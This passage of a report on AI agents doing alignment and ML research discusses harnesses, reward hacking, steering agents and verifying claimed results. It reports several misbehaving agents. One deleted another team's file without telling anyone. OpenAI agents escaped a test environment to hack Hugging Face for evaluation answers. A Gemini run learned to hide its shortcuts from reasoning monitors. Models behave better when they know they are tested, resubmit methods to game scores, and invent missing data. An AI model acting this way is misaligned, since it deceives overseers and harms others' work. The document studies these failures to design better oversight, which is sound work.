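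A smaller trial in the same study avoided the transfer problem by having the agents work on a production model from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but it covers only the ten failures the agents were told to fix, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more.

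### The harness as the main human contribution

Wen and colleagues conclude from their project that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, building the harness becomes people's main contribution.

One of Chen and colleagues' agents costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At that price a team can afford to try many bad ideas, and Anthropic suggests that this volume might make up for a lack of research taste. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, similarly argues that AI can search through more configurations of training algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. But a search finds only what scores well on its measure of success. Once a team can try many ideas, the quality of that measure limits the quality of the result, so people should spend their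 time on the measure.

Chen and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Parts of the harness seemed to matter more. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum where agents shared results cut the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial review of the literature cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was a single run, so these figures are only suggestive. The literature review also complicates the argument, because every agent in the 60 runs had read a survey of methods people had published, and nobody tested whether the agents could do without those earlier human ideas.

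A stronger objection is that a good measure may not exist. Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important, fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. They argue that this could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. Building better harnesses may not help, because a flawed harness would produce the same good scores as a sound one.

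AI systems may also share the work of building harnesses. In Chen and colleagues' study, AI systems already wrote the literature survey and approved the code. The researchers also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. People would then mainly find the examples and judge whether the test was realistic.

The argument is convincing for problems that already have a good measure, but there someone has already done the hard part. For other problems, designing the measure is much of the research. A team cannot write a benchmark for a kind of deception it has never seen, and it must understand deception well to know whether a benchmark measures it.

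### Faults in the brief and faults in the agent

Reward hacking is usually a fault in the specification, since the agent did what the score rewarded. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent freed up space as requested, but it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it didn't report the deletion. People forget to write down limits like this because a human colleague would know them without being told.

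The same test shows that reward hacking also depends on the model. Every model faced the same 25 scenarios, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of its runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company can therefore reduce reward hacking by choosing a different model as well as by writing a better specification.

Preventing agents from gaming the score cannot depend on the model alone, because long searches make rare events likely. If an agent games the score in 0.8% of attempts, independently each time, a search of 150 attempts has about a 70% chance of including at least one gamed attempt. A leaderboard makes this worse because it promotes the highest-scoring attempt, which is often one that successfully gamed the score.

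For this reason, some limits should be physical barriers that do not depend on the agent's restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Restricting agents' access may reduce their performance less than researchers expect. When Chen and colleagues cut off their agents' internet connection, they detected no loss in performance, though again from a single run. A team could let agents read the literature, then disconnect them before the scored work begins.

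### A penalty in the wrong place

A training accident at Google shows how a bad measure can make a problem look smaller while it grows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The model could then avoid the penalty either by stopping the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

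The model mostly learned to stop writing about shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

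These figures are worse together than separately. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A team that counted only the words would have reported a large improvement. It would also have damaged its best means of discovering the error, because the reasoning had become a less reliable record of what the model was doing.

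The run was small and was not part of any production model. But in a similar Google run, where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Signs that a score has stopped tracking the goal

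If the score keeps rising while the held-out result stays flat, the agents are probably learning the benchmark, and the team should add benchmarks that measure the same goal in other ways. Chen and colleagues found that agents working against a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised. Once a team has used the held-out test to choose between methods, that test has become part of the search, and the team needs a fresh one for the final check. The new test should come from a different source, because some shortcuts in the weak-to-strong project also worked on the harder test questions from the same subject.

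Sometimes the gains are no bigger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Luck can also inflate an honest agent's results. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would, on average, be about five points above that method's true value. The team should run the winner several more times with new random settings and report the average of those runs, excluding the original winning score.

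A method may also succeed without using something the problem is supposed to depend on. In the weak-to-strong project, a team could replace the teacher's labels with random ones and train again. If the score barely changes, the method is not learning from the teacher. Someone then has to read the method and decide whether it uses the strong model's own knowledge, which the project allowed, or a quirk of the dataset.

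When two measures of the same behaviour disagree, as the words and the solutions did at Google, the team should generally trust the one that training did not reward or penalise. It should then stop rewarding or penalising the other measure, so that it becomes informative again. A heavier penalty would teach the model to hide more.

A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a team can easily repeat the check by running the same task with and without such a line. If the results differ, the team should rely more on samples of the model's ordinary work.

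Finally, a score can improve while something nobody is measuring gets worse. For example, a model that refuses every request will never help with a harmful one, but it will also refuse all the harmless ones. In their work on larger models and on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested, so agents could not accept either change in exchange for a higher score.

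Whatever the fault, correcting the measure also puts earlier results in doubt. The team has to rescore the leading methods and any methods that agents built on them, because an agent may have copied a successful trick without recognizing it as a trick.

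## Steering work in progress and abandoning dead ends

A project can go wrong even with a good brief, so whoever directs the agents has to decide how often to check their work, what to look at, and when to redirect or end it. Checking too rarely wastes compute on failing approaches, while checking too often uses up the director's time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that people review less well when approval requests come too frequently.

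### Known and unknown destinations

How closely someone needs to watch the work depends on whether anyone can say in advance what success looks like. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, distinguishes destination-focused from direction-focused research. Making a training program run faster is destination-focused, because the goal is clear from the start. In direction-focused research, someone picks a path without knowing where it leads, for example by trying to find out why a model behaves oddly on one kind of question.

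When the goal is known, the director can mostly monitor the score, provided the score is sound. When it isn't, no score shows that the work has gone off course, and the best route may involve going backwards for a while. The director then needs to know which decisions the agents made, which approaches they abandoned, and which they never tried and why. One early mistake can invalidate every experiment that builds on it, and it becomes harder to trace as the work branches. The director also has to choose between lines of work that can't be compared on a common measure.

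Many projects alternate between exploring several directions and pursuing one to a defined end. According to the agenda, capabilities research relies more on work toward a defined end than safety research does. If so, agents will speed up capabilities research more, which is the imbalance Chan and colleagues worry about.

### How often to look, and at what

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how often humans should step in. Their system, *AutoResearchClaw*, takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine learning topics with seven patterns of human involvement, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Some runs produced no valid paper, and the last column below counts those as failures.

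| Where a person stepped in | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six important decisions | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every boundary between phases | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 5.19 | 5 |
| Before the experiments only | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments only | 5.08 | 3 |

People got the best results by stepping in at six important decisions, such as choosing the hypothesis and designing the experiment. Liu and colleagues think approving every stage did worse because approvals at minor stages added noise. With one run per topic, though, chance could easily explain a difference of two accepted papers. The paper also gives two conflicting counts of how often people intervened, so it's unclear how much human attention the improvement took.

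A person can usefully check whether the methods being compared produce different outcomes at all. On one of the topics, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples. Working alone, it got identical results for all eight and wrote them up anyway. Its automatic check on the numbers passed because they were real measurements. In the run with six checkpoints, a person asked the system to check whether the outcomes differed, and the resulting paper had real differences to report.

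Programmers also seem to learn to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Most of this work was ordinary software engineering, where mistakes usually show up sooner than in research.

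Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent detects that it is uncertain or stuck.

### How agents get stuck

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one agent work for about ten weeks on the design of an unusual image-recognition model. It tried roughly a hundred changes, one at a time. Nine of the first 13 improved the model, and the first accounted for about 80% of the total gain on the initial dataset. A plateau of 29 experiments followed, in which six changes helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept proposing plausible adjustments and did not detect that this kind of adjustment had stopped working.

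A director could have noticed the drop fairly early. An agent that still succeeded 70% of the time would have had only about a 1% chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts. Success rates fall naturally once the easy gains are gone, so a drop like this is a reason to look at the work, but not necessarily to stop it.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of the problem on the rule they gave the agent, which was to keep a change if it raised the score and reverse it otherwise. This prevented the agent from pursuing two rival designs at once, returning to an earlier branch, or combining two ideas that each fail alone. But some of the caution seems to have come from the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes even when the instructions allowed another bold attempt. Late in the project it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family"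 and then proposed another variation on the same design. This was a single run of one agent, so the balance between the two causes may differ elsewhere.

Other studies describe the same pattern. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports agents that found a helpful component in the first hour and often spent the rest of the run tuning around it. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents tended to keep patching the first approach that ran. Epoch AI's graders, described earlier, also saw models rely on first attempts.

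Agents can also give up too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the shadow evaluations described earlier, which gave each agent six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build could not exist. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and then stuck with a weaker fallback.

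Both agents were warned. Over fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of themselves, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second model repeated most of these failures on one of the questions, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents had to produce a paper and could not abandon the question, which may have contributed to the negative result. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed.

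Telling agents to "be more persistent" would therefore fix one failure and worsen another. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instead uses a periodic review of each agent's recent experiments. The reviewer checks whether the agent is changing direction without understanding why its experiments failed, or continuing to study a method that isn't producing progress, and then writes a policy for when that agent should switch.

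### Ways to redirect the work

A plateau can mean that the problem is nearly solved or that the run is stuck. A fresh run can show which is true when the run's own score can't. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight copies of the same agent on the same problem. Their best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. Each run mostly stayed with variations on its early ideas.

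Cai and colleagues' remedy is to branch the work on a schedule. A third and two thirds of the way through the budget, four new copies of the agent start from the current files but with an empty conversation history. Each gets about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues. Across 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs on the same total budget. On 11 of the tasks, clearing the history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Agents seem to keep returning to the same ideas when they can see their earlier reasoning. On a code-breaking task, though, the uninterrupted run did best, so interrupting an agent can also make its results worse.

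Another approach is to separate the agents that do the work from those that judge its direction. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents train a small language model and report to reviewers, which compare the evidence across experiments. A main agent then decides whether to continue a direction, verify it, branch from it or revise it. The system averaged 54.5 on seven benchmarks, against 46.5 for the best rival using the same underlying model. It also restricted what agents could do in an experiment, so the reviewers may account for only part of the difference.

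Both systems used a fixed evaluator to help choose between directions. Without one, a person has more to contribute, though the input can be quite small. The agent in *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for explaining models' behaviour, received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours. Most of those described were logistical, such as restarting the agent or reminding it to log its results. The most consequential was a nudge to "try radical approaches" after almost four hours, which got the agent off a plateau. The agent thought of the successful approach itself. When the researchers suggested a specific technique that it had already set aside, the agent tried it and confirmed that it did not help.

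*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), which describes a project on chip-design software, treats human suggestions as only hypotheses. One suggestion from the project's researchers led to a useful method, and another did not improve quality. The researchers were often more useful when they removed work. Of 16 interventions they selected for study, four cut back audits and procedures that had crowded out the research. The researchers also rejected assumptions that would have made a theorem easy to prove by changing the problem.

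Sometimes the agent needs different permissions more than advice. Safdar and Saadeldin ended their 29-experiment plateau by giving the agent access to published papers and permission to make larger changes to the code. The share of its proposals that changed the code, rather than only the settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to improve again. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

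### Can a model choose the next step better?

Anthropic tested whether models could make these decisions better than its own researchers. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher made a choice that led the session off course for a while. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

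These figures don't show that Claude is a better researcher than the people at Anthropic. Anthropic chose moments when the human decision had room for improvement, so 50% is easier to reach than it would be on ordinary decisions. It also chose detours that ended. A detour from which the researcher never recovered would have done more damage, and one that led to a discovery would have made the human choice look better. With 129 moments, chance could move each figure by about eight points either way.

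An AI judge that knows how the work turned out can more easily recognise the detour, but it may also favour whichever proposal looks most like what eventually worked. A Claude judge may simply prefer Claude's ideas. And since nobody carried out the proposals, one that sounded sensible but would have failed could still win.

To check the judge for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. So the judge does not pick Claude's proposals regardless of quality, although bias could still account for some of that 20%.

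The two results together give a sense of how far the models have to go. Let *w* be the share of all decisions in which the researcher's move is weak. If the 64% and 20% figures held generally, the model would win this share of decisions:

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This equals one half when *w* = 0.30 / 0.44, or about 0.68, so the model would win half of all decisions only if about 68% of the researchers' moves were weak. If a quarter were weak, it would win about 31%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because many real decisions are neither clearly weak nor clearly strong, and nobody knows how often Anthropic's researchers choose badly. The same calculation with November's 51% gives a threshold of about 97%, so the models improved considerably in five months.

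On these figures, a team whose researchers usually choose well would do worse if it let the model make every decision, but it could benefit from asking the model for a second opinion. Someone would still have to choose between the researcher's proposal and the model's without knowing how the session will end. Anthropic lists recognising a dead end among the things people still do better than Claude, though the 129 detours show that its researchers do not always recognise one in time.

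### Stopping rules and slow starters

When several ideas share a score, a simple rule can make most of the stopping decisions. Engineers who tune machine learning models often use successive halving. In the version that *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes, each round eliminates half the candidates and doubles the resources for the rest, so every round costs about the same. With sixteen ideas, where a unit might be a day on one chip, it works like this:

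| Round | Ideas running | Units for each | Cost of the round | Ideas kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 |

The total is 64 units, and the two finalists have each received 15. Giving all sixteen ideas the full 15 units would cost 240.

The saving depends on early scores predicting later ones. Suppose idea A scores 10 after one unit, 12 after three and 13 after seven, and then stops improving. Idea B needs more preparation and would score 4, 9 and 16 at the same points, then 25 at the end. If at least eight ideas beat 4 in the first round, the rule drops B after a single unit. A wins with 13, and the team never learns that B would have reached 25.

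This happens with real models too. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best learning algorithm from a group whose performance curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably from a group whose curves often crossed. The curves of research ideas probably cross more often than those of different settings of the same model, because some ideas need new data or tools before they can work. A low first score may also come from a programming error. *Agon* (2026) argues that AI systems abandon an idea after one negative result when a subtle bug is the likelier explanation, so it is worth checking the code of the weakest ideas before the first cut.

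Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, studied the problem on models that predict clicks on advertisements. They made no cuts until 10% of the training was done and varied the number of finalists. With 32 or more finalists out of 256 candidates, the rule kept the best candidate in all 100 trials. They also tried to predict each candidate's later performance from its early results, but the predictor had to learn from some complete runs, and using that compute for extra finalists worked better. In the sixteen-idea example, running four ideas to the end instead of two would raise the total from 64 units to 80 but would not save B, which went out in the first round.

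A director who knows why B starts slowly could save it using fewer units. If the director exempts B from the first two cuts, it runs as an extra idea in rounds 2 and 3, using two units and then four. By then B has scored 16 to A's 13, and it takes one of the two final places on merit. The whole search uses 70 units and ends with a score of 25 instead of 13.

Directors may use exemptions to protect their favourite ideas. One safeguard is to write down in advance why the idea should start slowly and what it should have achieved by a certain point. If B is still behind after seven units, the director abandons it.

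Similar choices arise within a single line of work. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) looked at 52 runs in which a language model repeatedly revised a control strategy. Half the runs found their best strategy by the fourth attempt. For a fixed total budget, runs of 10 to 20 attempts did better than single attempts or runs of 30. Only one of the 52 runs found the best strategy overall, which is another reason to start over several times before concluding that a problem has no better solution.

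Redirecting or stopping agents should also be technically easy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that operators be able to slow, pause, isolate or shut down an agent through controls that it cannot tamper with. Whoever controls the agent's environment should also undo the agent's effects where necessary, since stopping an agent does not restore a file it has deleted. Redirecting agents need not discard good work. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, a person's decision updates the record that the agents work from, so they continue without restarting. In one study, a person approved nine such decisions, including whether to accept calculations that had stopped improving and whether to extend the work to a second chemical composition.

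Successive halving can't decide such questions, because they depend on what the result is for. In the last phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, 18 experiments had produced two improvements, which together raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Safdar and Saadeldin stopped there rather than spend another week of computing on a longer test of the final design. They were studying how the agent behaved, and a more precise accuracy figure would not have changed their findings about its behavior.

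## Checking whether a result is true

When agents report that a change made a model better, someone has to decide whether to believe them. AI systems can produce such reports quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. It also lists ways such work goes wrong, including that code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, a fluent paper can hide unsupported claims, and AI reviewers can be coherent but lenient.

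### Evaluators from strongest to weakest

How much a team can trust a result depends largely on what checked it. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of evaluator: formal proof checkers, execution (running the code and testing what it does), AI judges, and a model's assessment of its own work. They leave out replication, which fits best between execution and AI judges.

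A formal proof checker is the strongest evaluator. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Unless the kernel has a bug, it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Few claims in AI research can take this form, though. A proof can establish that an algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, but not that a new mix of training data makes a model better at chemistry.

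Tests and benchmarks apply to far more of the work, and their results don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they cover only the cases that someone thought of. For example, if a sorting program is tested only on lists that are already in order, it will pass even if it returns its input unchanged.

In independent replication, someone else repeats the work to see whether the result appears again. This can show that the result was due to luck or depended on unrecorded steps, which a single run can't show. Replication is slower than a test. It is also less decisive, because a failure may be the fault of whoever repeated the work, and a success may repeat the original mistake.

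AI judges can assess almost anything, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Chen and colleagues cite early work in which AI judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. The judges favoured longer answers, in addition to having the familiar biases towards position and their own output. Their assessments also depend on what they are shown. In ResearchArena, a benchmark from the same survey, AI reviewers that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and data found that these ratings overstated the papers' quality.

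An AI judge can also become inadequate as the model it trains improves. In *Verifine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with an AI judge that scored its reasoning. With the first version of the judge, the model's reasoning score on a separate measure rose from 60.6 to 67.3, but the average error in its predicted paths grew from 1.05 to 1.11 metres. People then helped to correct the judge on cases where it was uncertain or inconsistent. A model trained with the third version scored 71.6 and had an average path error of 1.03 metres. The system asks for human help when progress stalls, or when the judge's scores stop matching results on a fixed set of examples annotated by people. This set is useful because people can't tell from the judge's scores alone that it has fallen behind.

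A model's assessment of itself is the weakest evidence. In the Mirror Loop experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in round three was enough to make the amount of new information rise again.

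### How strong the evidence for this order is

Chen and colleagues found that AI self-improvement has worked best where there are reliable ways to evaluate the results. Their best examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google systems that write many programs, run them and keep the ones that score best. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster code that Google uses in its AI infrastructure. Systems that produce whole research papers have a weaker record, because evaluating a paper requires judging its novelty and importance, which no program can do reliably.

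For the survey, Chen and colleagues found 871 papers from 2024 to 2026 by searching a preprint server for seven topics, then added 379 papers on subjects the search had covered poorly. Keyword rules sorted the papers into categories, and one person corrected the mistakes. Around 54 of the added papers were only loosely relevant but stayed in the total. About 74% of the papers dated from 2026, so other researchers had little time to test their findings. Companies publish only some of their work, so any survey misses much of the most advanced research.

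The main finding is a pattern that Chen and colleagues noticed while reading. They did not quantify the strength of each evaluator or the size of each improvement, and they say the pattern is not a measured law. Part of the pattern may arise simply because improvement is easier to demonstrate where a good test exists. If a system became much better at choosing research problems, its developers would struggle to prove it. Strong evaluators are also most common in mathematics and programming, where models were already good.

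The Mirror Loop is more direct evidence, because the researchers added a check while keeping the models and tasks the same, though it covers only four kinds of task. A team has good reason to use the strongest evaluator available, but it can't work out from the survey how much faster its models would improve if it built a better one.

### Seven checks on a claimed improvement

The evidence for most claims about a new model comes from running it, so a team has to make up for what its tests miss. Suppose an agent reports that a new data filter and a new training schedule together raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 60% to 63%. The team can check this claim in seven steps.

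1. Rerun the experiment from its record, using only the saved code, data, settings and software versions. This catches missing steps, mislabelled files and numbers that no experiment produced. Invented data are a real risk. In a benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, seven leading models faced tasks that they could not honestly complete. When data were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. A rerun can faithfully reproduce a result from invented data, so someone also has to trace where the data came from.

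2. Change the random seeds, the numbers that fix chance choices such as the order of the training examples. This catches luck. If two runs of the same method typically land about two points from their average, luck typically shifts the gap between one run of the old method and one of the new by 2.8 points. A three-point gain then means little. With eight runs of each method, luck shifts the gap between their averages by only about one point, and a three-point gain is convincing.

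3. Use data that neither the agent nor the model has seen. This catches methods that fit the test questions instead of the skill. A-Evolve-Training, a system that adjusted and retrained a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without people, detected this problem by itself. Its candidates kept setting records on its internal measure without improving on an external one. The system then began to treat the misleading measure as evidence against a candidate.

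4. Remove one component at a time. If the filter alone produces the full gain, the schedule contributed nothing. This catches wrong explanations, which can accompany correct results. In simulated physics experiments, agents have reached the right answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. The team should also try removing both components, because two parts that do the same job can each look useless when the other is still there.

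5. Search for leaked answers. The new filter may simply have kept more web pages that contain the test questions. This catches memorisation, which fresh questions from the same website could miss if the model had read the whole site. The team can search the training data for distinctive phrases from the test, then write new questions of similar difficulty.

6. Test at a larger scale. This catches gains that only small models show, as happened when Anthropic's weak-to-strong method did not transfer to a production model. Three sizes are more informative than two. If the gain is 3 points at one billion parameters, 1.5 at three billion and 0.7 at nine billion, there will probably be little left at 100 billion.

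7. Have someone uninvolved repeat the work from its written description, without the original code. This catches programs that don't do what their authors think they do. If the agent's filter removes short documents when it was meant to remove duplicates, rerunning its code will never reveal the mistake, but a second filter written from the description probably will. AI systems were not yet a dependable substitute for this person in mid-2026, when Chen and colleagues reported that they were still far from reliably reproducing prize-winning machine learning papers.

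Several steps need little human time, and a team can postpone the large training run until the checks that need less compute have found no problem. Together, the seven steps establish that the score really rose and why, but not whether the improvement was worth pursuing.

### Why one good test is not enough

A fairly accurate test can still pass more changes that don't help than changes that do. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 50 help, and a test passes 80% of the changes that help and 5% of those that don't. It would pass 40 changes that help and about 48 that don't.

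A second test with the same error rates makes a large difference, provided that its mistakes are independent of those of the first.

| | Real improvements | Other changes | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Pass one test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Pass both tests | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any test, the odds that a change is real are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A real improvement is 16 times as likely to pass as a false one (0.80 / 0.05 = 16), so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 16. One pass gives odds of 16 to 19, and two give 256 to 19.

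The share of proposed changes that are real matters as much as the test. Cheap agents let a team try many more ideas, and the extra ones may be less likely to work. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes were real, 14% of those that passed one test would be real, and 72% of those that passed both. If a team kept the same test while its agents tried more speculative ideas, its successes would become less reliable.

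The second test also rejects eight real improvements that had passed the first, so the team now loses 18 of the original 50. That loss is usually worth accepting when the next step is an expensive training run, but less so early in a project, when another look at a promising idea takes little effort.

### When both tests share a flaw

The jump from 46% to 93% depends on the second test failing for different reasons. Suppose that some of the 47.5 false improvements passed the first test because of a flaw that the second test also has. They will all pass again. Call their share *s*. The number of false improvements that pass both tests is then:

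47.5 × (*s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*))

If the second test still passes 80% of the real improvements, the results are:

| Share of false passes that come from a shared flaw | False improvements that pass both | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 93% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 82% |
| 50% | 24.9 | 56% |
| All | 47.5 | 40% |

Even a small overlap makes the second test much less useful. With a complete overlap, the second test removes eight real improvements and no false ones. If the second test is a copy of the first, it removes nothing and the share stays at 46%.

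Tests that the same model wrote are likely to share the same errors. Suppose an agent wrongly defines accuracy as the share of correct answers among the questions that a model attempted. It builds two tests on different sets of questions, and both ignore skipped questions. The tests look independent because they use different data and code, but a change that makes the tested model skip everything difficult will raise both scores.

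The problem is worse if that model also made the change, which Chen and colleagues call a self-confirming loop. When the system that produces the work and the system that judges it share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a study of models trained with rewards based on their own confidence. The rewards were too high for confident mistakes, so training reinforced the errors that the models made with the most confidence.

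Checking one model's judgments with a model from another company may still leave many errors undetected. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether translations of mathematical statements into Lean kept their meaning. Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Much of this agreement arose because most of those translations were correct. But an expert checked 72 of them and found that three of the 70 that both models had accepted were wrong. Gemini had rejected the other two, so even if both were wrong, it caught only two of five errors. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' warning that agreement between the two judges is not independent confirmation.

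Even separate proof checkers have accepted the same false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The official Lean kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof used two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

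An agent that can run both checkers, or read reports of their bugs, can search for a false proof that passes both, even though two unrelated bugs would rarely let the same false proof through by accident. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Similarly, two tests of a new model can be independent for an honest candidate but fail together when an agent has optimised against both. This is another reason to keep a held-out test out of the agents' reach.

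Lean's developers fixed the bug in the official checker within days and have since added more checkers. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. The developers also had AI translate con-leche into Rust. The translation would share any mistake in con-leche's method, but the consistency proof covers those mistakes. The two versions are very unlikely to share a compiler bug because they use different compilers. Before adding a checker, someone had worked out which mistakes it would share with the others.

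A team can check whether its tests make the same mistakes by running them on ideas already known to fail. If two tests are independent and each wrongly accepts 5% of false improvements, only one false improvement in 400 should pass both. A team with 200 failed ideas from earlier projects should therefore expect at most one to pass both. If ten do, the tests share a flaw, and those ten are the best place to start looking for it.

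### What a proof checker settles

In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of major open problems, often with versions written in Lean. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which mathematical functions need an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a much higher standard than that of an ordinary journal article.

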